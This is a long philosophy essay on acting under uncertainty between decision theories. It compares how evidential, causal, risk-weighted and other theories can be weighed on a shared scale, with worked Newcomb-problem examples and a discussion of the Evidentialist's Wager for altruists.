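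Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, proves a theorem that covers both theories. It starts with two rankings, one of preferences and one of comparative beliefs, and both allow for suppositions. For example, someone might prefer a walk, supposing that it is sunny, to staying in with a book, supposing that it rains. She might also think that rain, supposing that it is cloudy, is more likely than a breeze, supposing that it is sunny. If her rankings satisfy Joyce's axioms, they determine a unique probability for each proposition on each supposition. They also determine a utility u for each fully specified outcome W, which is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. The value of an act A, on the supposition that she performs it, is:

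V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes W, of P(W on the supposition that A) × u(W)

If supposing an act works like learning that the agent will perform it, the probabilities are ordinary conditional ones and the formula is EDT's. If it works like imagining what the act would bring about, the formula is CDT's. The utilities u(W) don't depend on the supposition. Joyce takes this to confirm that the two theories disagree about the point of view from which a person should evaluate her acts, and are not rival accounts of value. According to *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, a wide range of other decision theories also differ in how they treat supposition. The same approach might put those theories on the scale too, provided they rank options by expected value.

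Joyce includes beliefs as well as preferences because, in Jeffrey's version of EDT, preferences alone usually don't settle a person's utilities, even after we fix the unit and zero point. Suppose that someone's present prospects are worth 0 to her, the best possible outcome is worth 1 and an intermediate outcome is worth 0.5. Assuming that nothing is as bad for her as −1, a result by Ethan Bolker, explained in Joyce's *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000), implies that her preferences could fit a value of two thirds for the intermediate outcome equally well, as long as her probabilities change to match. That would leave the stakes in a decision indeterminate. Information about which events she finds more likely rules out the alternative probabilities, and therefore the alternative utilities.

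The theorem still can't produce both value functions directly from one person's rankings. When she supposes that she takes one box, EDT requires her to become more confident that the opaque box is full and CDT requires her not to, so she can't satisfy both.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by using only a supposition on which the theories agree, since rankings on a single supposition are enough to construct a value function. They choose a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't". Supposing this tells a person nothing new, and making it true would change nothing, so both theories leave her beliefs and preferences as they are.

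Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting $1,000 for certain and having a 1% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing is worth 0 and $1,000 is worth 1, then $1 million is worth 100. Evidentialists and causalists can agree on these values because the choice involves no predictor. They can then use the same values in Newcomb's problem, each with their own probabilities.

The method has one exception, which MacAskill and colleagues give in a footnote. It fails if someone is certain that an outcome won't happen but thinks it might have happened if something else had been the case. The footnote has no example, but a two-boxer who is certain she will take both boxes fits. She has zero credence in getting exactly $1 million, but if she thinks the opaque box might be full, she also thinks she might get exactly that by taking one box. Her rankings on a tautology don't settle how much this outcome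 is worth, because the formula for its value would divide by its probability of zero. The problem disappears if she has any credence above zero that she will take one box.

Matching the theories on a tautology shows that their value functions have the same shape, so the million is worth 100 times as much as the thousand on both. But Joyce's theorem still leaves the unit open, so it allows values of 1 and 100 for EDT and 1,000 and 100,000 for CDT. The reason for using the same unit is still that accepting a different decision theory doesn't give anyone a reason to care more about money. The theorem doesn't replace this argument, but it makes it easier to believe by showing that one ranking of outcomes can serve both theories.

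### Matching the theories where they agree

In his 2014 thesis, MacAskill suggested a simpler way to put EDT and CDT on one scale, using the many cases where the two kinds of probability coincide and the theories therefore give the same advice. In the exam case, for instance, we could stipulate that the gap of 0.7 between studying and not studying is the same size on both theories.

Similar methods have given inconsistent results in ethics, because the exchange rate between two theories can depend on which point of agreement is used to match their units. *Moral Uncertainty* compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The value of a life is its length in years for a utilitarian and the square root of its length for a prioritarian. Suppose that two people aged 16 will each live to 25 if someone saves them. Both theories imply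 that saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so this is a point of agreement. Saving one person is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 to the prioritarian, which makes the exchange rate 9 to 1. If the two people are instead 64 and will live to 73, the theories agree in the same way, but saving one person is worth 9 to the utilitarian and only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, which makes the rate about 16.5 to 1.

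This can't happen with EDT and CDT if their value functions have the same shape. An exchange rate that makes the gap equal in the exam case also makes it equal in every other case where the probabilities coincide. MacAskill's earlier method therefore gives the same scale as the later one, but it also has the same weakness. A version of CDT with values multiplied by 1,000 would still recommend that the student study, so a shared recommendation doesn't show that the theories assign the same stakes to the choice.

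### Does a shared scale favor EDT?

A shared scale might seem to favour EDT unfairly, because in the standard Newcomb's problem it lets a credence of just over 0.1% in EDT outweigh almost complete confidence in CDT. MacAskill and colleagues, who argue that altruists should generally follow EDT, consider this objection using an analogy with total and average utilitarianism. The first tells people to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, and the second to maximise the average.

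The total and average views agree if only one person exists, so we could match their units there. But in a world of n people, giving each person one more unit of welfare is worth n on the total view and 1 on the average view. Hedden, in a passage that *Moral Uncertainty* quotes, imagines a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness is now 1, the policy is a loss of 0.5 on the average view. On the total view it is a gain of 6 billion, because total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion. The stakes are therefore 12 billion times higher on the total view, so anyone whose credence in the average view is below about 99.99999999% should favor the policy. Hedden finds this crazy, and some philosophers conclude that we shouldn't match the theories in this way.

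MacAskill and colleagues reply that the analogy fails. When total and average utilitarianism are matched in a one-person world, they say, the stakes are never higher on the average view, whereas a shared value function sometimes makes the stakes higher for CDT than for EDT. In their example, Evil Twin, a woman can take one or both of two boxes. The first certainly holds $10,000 for an effective charity. The second holds $20,000 for the same charity if a 99% reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and will certainly choose as she does. The twin gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels out a dollar given to the charity.

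Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $10,000, because she has no influence on her twin. Under EDT, one-boxing is better by $19,800 − $10,200 = $9,600 if we count only the payoff from her own choice. But if she takes one box, so does he, and the anti-charity's expected gain is then $4,800 higher than if they both took two. This reduces one-boxing's net advantage under EDT to $4,800. MDT therefore recommends one-boxing if her credence in EDT is above about 68%, compared with 51% if she had no twin.

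The example shows that correlations with other people can reduce the stakes for EDT. CDT has the higher stakes here even without the twin, and High-Stakes Predictor II is a far more extreme case of this, with a million lives at stake under CDT and a stick of gum under EDT.

The claim about average utilitarianism is also too strong. It holds only when a choice doesn't affect how many people there will be. If a policy doubled the population and halved average happiness, total happiness would stay the same, so the policy would be neutral on the total view but a disaster on the average view. So cases where the stakes favor the other side distinguish the two comparisons less sharply than MacAskill and colleagues suggest.

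A better reply to the objection is that a scale can be fair even if it often gives one theory more influence. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with the first atomic test. Before the test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad than it would be. Similarly, if a choice is worth $979,000 according to EDT and $1,000 according to CDT, a fair comparison should reflect the difference.

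The shared scale doesn't commit anyone to EDT. In his 2016 article, MacAskill used the same difference in stakes to argue for CDT. Whether altruists should usually follow EDT depends mainly on how many other people's choices are correlated with theirs.

Someone who still thinks the scale is unfair could adjust it to give each theory an equal say. Ted Lockhart defends a principle of this kind for moral theories, which he compares to counting every vote equally. Applying it separately to each choice between two options would always make the stakes equal for EDT and CDT, so a million lives on one theory would count for no more than a stick of gum on the other, and MDT would become My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, also argues that rules meant to avoid comparing values across moral theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse according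 to every theory the person takes seriously.

### Can a decision theory imply that a choice matters more?

The shared scale assumes that CDT and EDT imply nothing about how much choices matter. One reason to doubt this is that two moral theories can rank every option the same way and still imply different stakes. *Moral Uncertainty* calls the theory with higher stakes an amplified version of the other.

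In the book's example, Sophie believes that her family's welfare counts for more than a stranger's because of her relationship to them. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. She might have decided that family relationships add no value, or that she is related to everyone in the way that matters. Her new view would recommend the same acts in either case, but saving a stranger would matter more to her if she had decided that she is related to everyone.

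The book deals with moral theories and sets aside uncertainty about rational choice, but we can imagine a similar case for decision theories. Suppose an evidentialist converts to CDT. She might think that outcomes matter as much as before and that she had only been using the wrong probabilities. Or she might be so impressed by the idea of making things happen that she thinks all her choices matter more than she had realised.

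If she means that an outcome is better when she is responsible for it, that is a claim about value and belongs in the value function both theories share, so EDT would count it too. To have an amplified version of CDT, she would have to think the same outcome, with the same probability, gives her a stronger reason to act if CDT is correct than if EDT is. It is hard to see what could make that true, especially in cases like the exam, where the theories don't disagree about anything else.

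She might still not be certain that it is false. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that people in this position should divide their credence between the versions. Suppose her credence in EDT is 0.1, and she divides the other 0.9 between ordinary CDT and a version whose stakes are 1,000 times higher. In the standard Newcomb's problem, EDT contributes $97,900 in favor of one-boxing. If her credence in the amplified version of CDT is 0.01, the two versions together contribute $10,890 in favor of two-boxing, so she should take one box. If it is 0.1, they contribute $100,800, so she should take both. An amplified version of EDT would favor one-boxing, and she has no obvious reason to find it less plausible.

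"Amplified CDT" may also be just another name for CDT. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about mass. Some think there are only facts about how massive things are relative to each other, so doubling every mass would change nothing. Others think each object has its own amount of mass, so doubling every mass would make a different universe. *Moral Uncertainty* defends a view of the second kind about the strength of reasons. If that view is right, there is a fact about whether CDT's stakes are higher than they seem, and the shared scale is a plausible account of it. If there are no facts about strength beyond each theory's rankings, the scale is a convention, and MDT's advice in Newcomb's problem partly depends on it. But given that the theories' value functions have the same shape, it is the only convention on which they assign the same values whenever they agree about the probabilities.

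## What if the rival theories measure value in different ways?

EDT and CDT fit on one scale because both average the values of the same outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they use. Other decision theories also deserve some credence, but some of them compare an option with its alternatives before scoring it, and others give no numbers at all. MDT needs either a way to include these theories in the sum or a good reason to leave them out.

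### Caution about risk

Suppose someone can have 40 units of value for certain, or toss a fair coin for 100 units or nothing. Expected utility theory recommends the toss, which is worth 50. Many people would take the 40 and see no mistake in doing so. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this by giving each person a risk function, r, which turns probabilities into weights. For a gamble with two outcomes:

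Value = worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses r(p) = p² to represent a cautious person. For her the toss is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she should take the 40.

Now suppose she is unsure which theory is right and has credence c in expected utility theory. The toss has an MEV of c × 50 + (1 − c) × 25, and the sure thing is worth 40 on both theories. MDT therefore recommends the toss only if c is above 60%.

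That figure depends on matching the theories at guaranteed outcomes, so that a guaranteed 40 counts for 40 on each. We could instead match them at the toss by doubling all the risk-weighted values. The toss would then be worth 50 on both theories, the sure thing would be worth 80 on the cautious one, and the threshold would rise to 75%. But this would imply that guaranteed goods matter twice as much if the cautious theory is correct, and nothing in that theory supports this. An attitude to risk doesn't affect the value of an outcome that involves no risk, so guaranteed outcomes seem the right place to match the theories.

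Matching there favors neither side. The threshold would be 20% if the sure amount were 30, and 80% if it were 45. In effect, MDT makes her moderately cautious, with the risk function c × p + (1 − c) × p².

It is harder to say where the values of the outcomes come from. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of $1 million values the million 100 times as much as the $1,000. With a risk function of p², the 1% chance has a weight of 0.0001, so the same indifference implies that the million is worth 10,000 times as much. The method that MacAskill and colleagues use for EDT and CDT relies on choices where those theories agree, but expected utility theory and risk-weighted theory imply different values for the outcomes in almost any choice between gambles. To give them a shared value function, we need values from some other source, such as the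 number of lives saved.

In Newcomb's problem, this kind of caution happens to make no difference. With a 99% reliable predictor, a risk-weighted evidentialist values one-boxing at $980,100 and two-boxing at $1,100. The gap is $979,000, the same as without risk weighting. A risk-weighted causalist still values two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing. A person can therefore divide her credence in each theory between its bold and cautious versions without changing what MDT recommends.

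### Benchmark theory and maximin

Wedgwood's benchmark theory scores an option by how far it is above or below the average of the available options. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +500 and one-boxing −500, whether the opaque box is full or empty. MDT uses only the differences between options, so it doesn't matter that these scores are much smaller than EDT's $990,000. The difference here is $1,000, the same as for CDT. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in EDT, 0.6 in CDT and 0.3 in benchmark theory should therefore treat one-boxing as better by $97,000, just as if she had a credence of 0.9 in CDT.

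But the average depends on which options she has. If she could also walk away with nothing, the average would be $667,000 with the opaque box full and $333 with it empty.

| | Score if the box is full | Score if the box is empty | Value under benchmark theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | +333,000 | −333 | +329,667 |
| Take both boxes | +334,000 | +667 | +4,000 |

Benchmark theory now recommends one-boxing by more than $325,000. Walking away lowers the average much more when the box is full, so facing a full box now earns a high score, and one-boxing is evidence of a full box. With her credence of 0.3, the theory's contribution to MEV changes from $300 in favor of two-boxing to $97,700 in favor of one-boxing. A defender could exclude options that nobody would seriously consider, but would then need a rule for identifying them, and the theory's contribution would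 depend on that rule.

Maximin is the rule to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The obvious number to put in the sum for each option is the value of its worst outcome. The coin toss is then worth 0 under maximin and the sure thing 40, so someone who divides her credence between expected utility theory and maximin should toss the coin only if her credence in expected utility theory is above 80%.

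Because maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, it can assign an enormous difference in value between two options. For example, a deal might gain 1,000 units but carry a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000,000 instead. Accepting is better than refusing by almost 1,000 under expected utility theory but worse by 1,000,000 under maximin, so a credence of just over 0.1% in maximin is enough for MDT to recommend refusing.

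Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes a standard reason to think maximin is wrong. Someone can choose 1 unit for certain or a gamble that gives her 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She then gets a second choice, between 1 unit for certain and a gamble that gives her 3 if it doesn't rain and nothing if it does. Maximin recommends the certain unit both times, for a total of 2, though taking both gambles would have given her 3 whatever the weather.

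Pettigrew also proposes that a correct decision theory should permit its own use when a person applies it to the choice of which decision theory to use. Expected utility theory passes this test and risk-weighted expected utility fails it. Arguments like these can lower a person's credence in a theory, but credence in maximin would have to be extremely low for it to be harmless in the case of the one-in-a-billion loss.

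Maximin may not even justify the numbers, because a person applying it needs to know only which worst outcome is better, not by how much. She can take the sizes of the differences from the value function that EDT and CDT share, but a follower of maximin could object that the theory never used those sizes.

### Theories that rank or forbid

MacAskill calls a theory merely ordinal if it ranks options but implies nothing about the distances between them. Some theories provide even less structure. For example, a rule might forbid any option that does worse than some alternative in every state of the world, and permit everything else. In Newcomb's problem, this rule forbids one-boxing but doesn't specify how serious a mistake it is. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, suggests that sorting options into permissible and impermissible may be the only thing every theory of what to do has to do. If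 so, theories can have almost any structure beyond that.

MDT can't multiply a ranking like "first place" or a verdict like "forbidden" by a credence of 0.3. It also can't easily include a theory that leaves some options incomparable. For example, someone might think that a job near her family is neither better nor worse than a job she would love, but not exactly as good either. As MacAskill and colleagues note in *Moral Uncertainty*, a single number for each option can't represent such a view. Tarsney mentions giving each option two numbers, so that one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high on both. MDT could then add up each number separately, but the options would often still be incomparable on the totals.

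Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a way around this problem for moral theories. The Ten Commandments contain no measure of how bad it is to covet, but a person can still ask how much she would want to avoid coveting if the Commandments were true. The strength of that desire then serves as the measure. For decision theories, the natural answer often comes from the shared value function. If she wants money and supposes that the rule against beaten options is correct, she presumably wants to take both boxes about as much as she wants $1,000. That is sensible, but the rule itself doesn't specify how much is at stake.

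### Credences without exact values

The sum also needs exact credences, and people often don't have them. Someone might only be able to say that her credence in EDT is between 1% and 30%. According to van Capelleveen (2022), in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, expected values are not well defined when credences are imprecise, so a rule to maximise them doesn't apply.

In Newcomb's problem this often does no harm. Her credence that the opaque box is full can be as vague as she likes, because it doesn't affect the stakes. A credence in EDT of between 1% and 30% is also precise enough, because one-boxing has the higher MEV throughout that range. But if her credence in EDT ranges from 0.05% to 5%, two-boxing is better by $510 at the bottom of the range and one-boxing is better by $48,000 at the top.

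Decision theorists have proposed many rules for such cases. One, Maximality, permits any option unless some alternative beats it on every credence in the range, so here it permits both. Another recommends the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, the lowest MEV is $500,245 for one-boxing and $476,500 for two-boxing, so she should take one box. If she is certain the box is empty, the figures are $495 and $1,005, so she should take both. Her guess about the box therefore changes this rule's advice, though it never affected MDT's advice when her credences were exact.

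Someone with imprecise credences may well be unsure which rule for handling them is right, and van Capelleveen argues that no plausible rule can take that uncertainty into account. Any rule that did would itself have to handle imprecise credences, so it would be a variation on one of the rules in dispute. It would be strange to insist on it while doubting the rule it came from. Van Capelleveen concludes that people should follow whichever rule for imprecise credences is correct, even if they have no idea which one that is.

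In *Moral Uncertainty*, by contrast, MacAskill and colleagues are confident that everything they say would also hold for imprecise credences. This seems right when the stakes are lopsided enough for one option to win across the whole range of credences. It is much less convincing near the threshold, where the answer depends on the choice of rule.

### Giving every theory an equal say

When two theories measure value but share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues suggest variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's values so that their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 1. We then weight the rescaled values by credence. The aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

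With only two options, normalizing the variance removes hedging, as Lockhart's principle does. Each option's value is half the stakes away from the mean, so the variance is the square of half the stakes. Setting the variance to 1 makes the stakes 2 for every theory that isn't indifferent. For someone with a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT, two-boxing is then better by 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, however large the original stakes were for EDT.

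Baker objects to this with a moral example. Someone divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the global poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that advises people to take it easy. If she normalises the two theories' values, Dudeism's case for going bowling counts as much in her decision as Singer's case for famine relief.

Adding options can restore the difference in stakes. Suppose we add a certain $0 and a certain $1,000,000, each of which has the same value under EDT and CDT, and normalise over all four options. If she thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $495,000 for EDT and $354,000 for CDT. Dividing each theory's values by its standard deviation changes the relative stakes ratio from 979 to about 700.

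| Method | Take one box if credence in EDT is above |
| --- | --- |
| Normalise over one-boxing and two-boxing | 50% |
| Normalise over those and the two certain amounts | 0.14% |
| Use the shared scale without normalising | 0.10% |

The more options we include on which the theories agree, the closer we get to the shared scale. So the choice of options greatly affects the result and needs a justification.

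Normalising can give awkward results. In the Four-box Predictor, what she should do depends on whether she faces the problem as one choice or two. If she normalises over all four options together, EDT and CDT have almost the same variance, because each has a million lives at stake in one half of the problem. She should therefore still leave the box with the gum and take the one with the wish. If she faces the two halves as separate choices and normalises each time, a credence of 0.9 in CDT makes her risk a million lives by taking the gum as well.

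Baker reports that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favor normalising over the options available in a given choice. Tarsney argues that this makes decisions depend on options nobody would take. For example, a choice might include nine reasonable options and one that is terrible according to every theory. The gap between the best option and the terrible one is ten times the gap between the best and the second-worst according to half the theories, and ten billion times according to the other half. After normalising, the second group of theories has almost no influence on which reasonable option is chosen, simply because the terrible option is so much worse according to them.

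Normalising over all possible options would avoid this, but it would require choosing how to weight an infinite set of options, and the variance might not exist.

*Moral Uncertainty* proposes normalisation for theories whose values can't be compared, so none of this is an argument against using the shared scale for EDT and CDT.

### Turning ranks into votes

MacAskill uses a voting method, the Borda count, for theories that only rank options. An option's score under each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We then weight each score by our credence in the theory and add up the results. To combine ranking theories with theories that measure value, MacAskill would also normalise the variance of all the scores.

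We can try this on Newcomb's problem using only EDT's and CDT's rankings of the options. With a credence of 0.6 in CDT and 0.4 in EDT, two-boxing scores 0.2 and one-boxing −0.2. Now suppose the chooser can instead walk away with $100,000, and that she again thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. CDT ranks walking away last, and EDT ranks it between one-boxing and two-boxing.

| | Points from CDT | Points from EDT | Weighted score |
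| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 0 | +2 | 0.8 |
| Take both boxes | +2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Walk away with $100,000 | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

One-boxing now wins, even though neither theory recommends walking away. The credence in EDT needed to favor one-boxing has fallen from 50% to about 33%. If she could instead choose among eight different sums between $11,000 and $500,000, it would fall to 10%.

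This looks reasonable here because we know the rankings reflect amounts of money, so each extra sum that falls between one-boxing and two-boxing in EDT's ranking is a sign that the two are far apart. Tarsney objects that if a theory only ranks options, there are no distances between them for the extra options to reveal, and the change of verdict is unjustified.

Normalising the scores can make the effect stronger. In another of Tarsney's cases, ten ranking theories agree that only a hundred of a million options are good. Nine also rank the bad options, while the tenth treats them as equal. The tenth theory's scores therefore vary much less, so normalising makes its ranking of the good options count about 58 times as much as each of the others' at the same credence.

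### Combining theories in two stages

The Borda count adds structure to theories that lack it. We could instead ignore every theory's numbers and choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Tarsney shows that this can lead to a worse total according to every theory. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories and makes three choices, each between two options. Each time, two theories favor one option by 1 unit and the third favors the other by 10, with a different theory in the minority each time. If she sides with the majority every time, as this rule requires, she gets a total of 2 according to each theory. The opposite choices would have given her 10 according to each.

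Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage method. A person first groups the theories that can be combined in the same way and combines each group. For example, she adds up the values from theories whose numbers are comparable. She then treats each result as a single theory and holds a vote among them, using only the kinds of information that all the theories provide.

Suppose her credences are 0.1 in EDT, 0.6 in CDT and 0.3 in the rule that forbids options that do worse in every state. In Newcomb's problem, the credence-weighted advantage of one-boxing under EDT is $97,900, and that of two-boxing under CDT is $600, so the two theories together favor one-boxing. Their combined credence of 0.7 then counts toward one-boxing, against 0.3 for two-boxing, and she should take one box.

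The theories that recommend two-boxing have 90% of her credence, yet CDT's share is counted in favor of one-boxing. Anyone willing to hedge between EDT and CDT can accept that. The problem is more serious if she moves credence from CDT to the rule until the rule has 0.51. The rule then wins the vote no matter what is in the boxes, so by this method she should give up a million lives for a stick of gum in High-Stakes Predictor I. The method hedges within a group of comparable theories but not between groups. Tarsney calls it the least bad of the approaches, which seems fair.

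### Can a tiny credence take over?

Even theories that fit easily into the sum can have too much influence on it. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a woman vast value in return for her wallet. She is almost certain he is lying, but if the promise is big enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine the choice in this way.

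MDT is open to the same worry. In High-Stakes Predictor I, someone with a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT should take both boxes if a million lives are at stake, but only one box if the number of lives is large enough. For any credence in EDT above zero, there is some number of lives at which she should take one box. If an outcome could have infinite value, any credence above zero would be enough, and if infinite gains and losses were both possible, the sum might be undefined.

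Moral theories cause more trouble here than decision theories do. Under a moral theory, telling a lie can be unimaginably bad. But under EDT, CDT, maximin and risk-weighted expected utility, an option's value lies somewhere between the values of its worst and best outcomes. Leaving aside amplified versions, these theories can't raise the stakes beyond what the outcomes allow, so a tiny credence in one of them can determine the choice only when a person faces a vast gain or loss.

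MacAskill's reply is that fanaticism is a general problem. Whoever deals with the mugger by putting a limit on value should do the same for MDT. Baker shows how such a limit could work, using the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which leaves small values almost unchanged and never exceeds 100. In one example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected value | Expected value with the limit |
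| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Option 2 | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

The limit makes the moderate theory win instead of the fanatical one. But limits also have a drawback, as another of Baker's examples shows. If 100,000 is at stake on a theory with a credence of 0.49 and 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 0.51, the limit shrinks both stakes to almost exactly 100, and the person should follow the second theory even though its original stakes are a tenth as large.

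Baker's main objection to limits is that people who are uncertain about ethics can't just impose one. They probably have some credence in a moral theory on which each extra happy life adds as much value as the last, so that value has no upper limit. MDT avoids part of this difficulty. People who think value is limited can put the limit in the value function that EDT and CDT share, and it will apply to both the mugger and the predictor. If no outcome is worth more than a million sticks of gum, the threshold in High-Stakes Predictor I can't fall much below one in a million. But if they are unsure whether value has a limit, a weighted average of limited and unlimited values has no limit either. Their doubts about whether to be this cautious also become doubts about MDT itself.

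Risk-weighting doesn't solve the problem either. A risk function of p² gives a one-in-a-trillion chance a far smaller weight, but a large enough prize will still dominate the decision. Normalising over two options stops the fanatical theory from dominating, but it also prevents hedging. Makins describes swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same thing, and for MDT that seems right. Anyone who wants a 1% credence in EDT to matter when a million lives are at stake has to explain why a much smaller credence shouldn't matter when far more lives are at stake.

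### Does MDT inherit the faults of bad theories?

MacAskill raises one more objection to his own rule. If someone has a high credence in any theory with an ugly formal property, and faces a decision where that theory has the higher stakes, MDT will recommend what the theory recommends and so share its ugly property.

MacAskill thinks this is how it should be, because the fault lies in her credences, and a rule for acting on them can't be expected to repair them. He draws a comparison with the utilitarian view that people should maximise expected wellbeing. That view implies that someone with strong evidence that her spouse is the Devil should kill him, but this is no objection to the view, because the problem is her misleading evidence. MacAskill admits that a small credence in a bad theory could have the same effect if far more were at stake under that theory than under its rivals, but he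 regards such cases as marginal.

An example with benchmark theory suggests that they may not be so marginal. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5% in benchmark theory and 99.5% in CDT. In the standard Newcomb's problem, MDT recommends taking both boxes, as both theories do. If she can also walk away with nothing, benchmark theory favors one-boxing by about $325,667. Weighted by her credences, that comes to about $1,628 in favor of one-boxing, against $995 in favor of two-boxing from CDT. MDT now recommends taking one box, because of an option she would never choose. Her credences are not outlandish, and the amounts of money are the usual ones.

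Pettigrew's two bets on the weather raise a different difficulty. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and an agent divides her credence between expected utility theory and maximin. In each choice, the gamble is better by 0.5 under expected utility theory, and the sure thing is better by 1 under maximin. If her credence in maximin is above a third, MDT recommends the sure thing both times, and she ends up with 2 units when she could have had 3 by taking both gambles. MacAskill's reply doesn't quite fit this case, because even maximin ranks a guaranteed 3 above a guaranteed 2. If she knows both choices are coming, she can apply MDT to them as a single plan, and both theories will favor taking the two gambles. If the second choice comes as a surprise, she has already accepted the first sure thing and can no longer guarantee herself 3.

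## Does the rule tell altruists to follow evidential decision theory?

MacAskill and colleagues argue, in what they call the Evidentialist's Wager, that an altruist who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should typically act on EDT, even if she finds CDT much more credible.

Two of the Wager's three premises are familiar. Expert disagreement means that nobody should be close to certain of CDT, and people should hedge when the stakes are lopsided enough. The new premise is that the universe is probably very big, and many people in it will face similar choices and think about them in similar ways. An altruist's choice gives her evidence about what these people choose but doesn't influence them, so their choices raise the stakes for EDT but not for CDT.

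### How many similar people does it take?

In Moral Newcomb, one box certainly holds one dose of a cure, and the other holds ten if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. Each dose saves a life. With a 99% reliable predictor and nobody else involved, the values under EDT are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

So one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, and two-boxing is better by one life under CDT. If her credence is only 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT, the weighted advantage is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 of a life for one-boxing and 0.99 of a life for two-boxing. For these to be equal, one-boxing would have to be better by 99 lives under EDT, which is 11.25 times as many.

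Now suppose that other people face the same problem, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. For each of them, her one-boxing is evidence of another 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives saved. (This matches the earlier 0.088 only because the credence and the correlation are both 1%.) For the options to tie, the stakes for EDT have to rise from 8.8 to 99 lives, which takes 90.2 / 0.088 = 1,025 such people. With one more, MDT recommends one-boxing.

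In general, if there are n such people and her one-boxing raises the probability that each of them one-boxes by d, the stakes for EDT are 8.8 × (1 + n × d). The table shows roughly how many people it takes at other credences.

| Credence in EDT | People needed if d is 1% | People needed if d is one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 1,025 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 113 million |
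| 0.0001% | 11 million | 114 billion |

For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. About one in ten trillion of those people would have to be correlated with her at the 1% level. Bostrom's figures are 10³⁴ years of life for a future in which people settle space and 10⁵⁴ for one in which they live mainly as digital minds.

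An altruist's choice might not give her any new evidence about these people. She may already be able to predict from her inclinations what similar people will do, as Eells argued about Susan's desire to smoke. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that similar people also resemble her in how they respond to their inclinations, and that she learns how she responds only when she chooses. This seems right for someone who is undecided, but it is less clear for someone who has settled on a decision theory and can confidently predict her own choice.

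### Where would an altruist meet such a choice?

Bostrom's estimates count people, and perhaps hardly any of them will ever face a reliable predictor with boxes of medicine. In most charitable choices, CDT and EDT agree. If a donation saves lives, both recommend it, though the stakes are higher under EDT because donating is also evidence that similar people donate.

But correlations can create a conflict without a predictor. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers civilisations too far away for us to affect. If we give some weight to their values, it is more likely that they give some weight to ours. According to CDT, doing this only to get something in return is wasted effort.

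Suppose an altruist can spend her resources on her own aims, which is worth 10 to her, or on a compromise that is worth 6 to her and also serves a distant civilization. Distant agents face the same choice, and each of their compromises would also be worth 6 to her. Under CDT, compromising is worth 4 less to her than pursuing her own aims. If each distant agent is one percentage point more likely to compromise when she does, each adds 0.06 to the value of compromising under EDT, so EDT favors compromising if there are at least 67 of them. If she has 1% credence in EDT and the rest in CDT, MDT favors compromising if there are at least 6,667.

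*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that any credence in EDT above zero may create a wager in favor of taking such cooperation into account. Its mathematical model assumes EDT and leaves out uncertainty about decision theory. It also sets aside how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other, which may be the hardest part in practice.

### Why the argument needs altruism

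Someone who wants the doses only for her own family doesn't care whether strangers save lives elsewhere. Her stakes under EDT stay at 8.8 no matter how many people resemble her, and MDT recommends one-boxing only if her credence in EDT is above about 10%.

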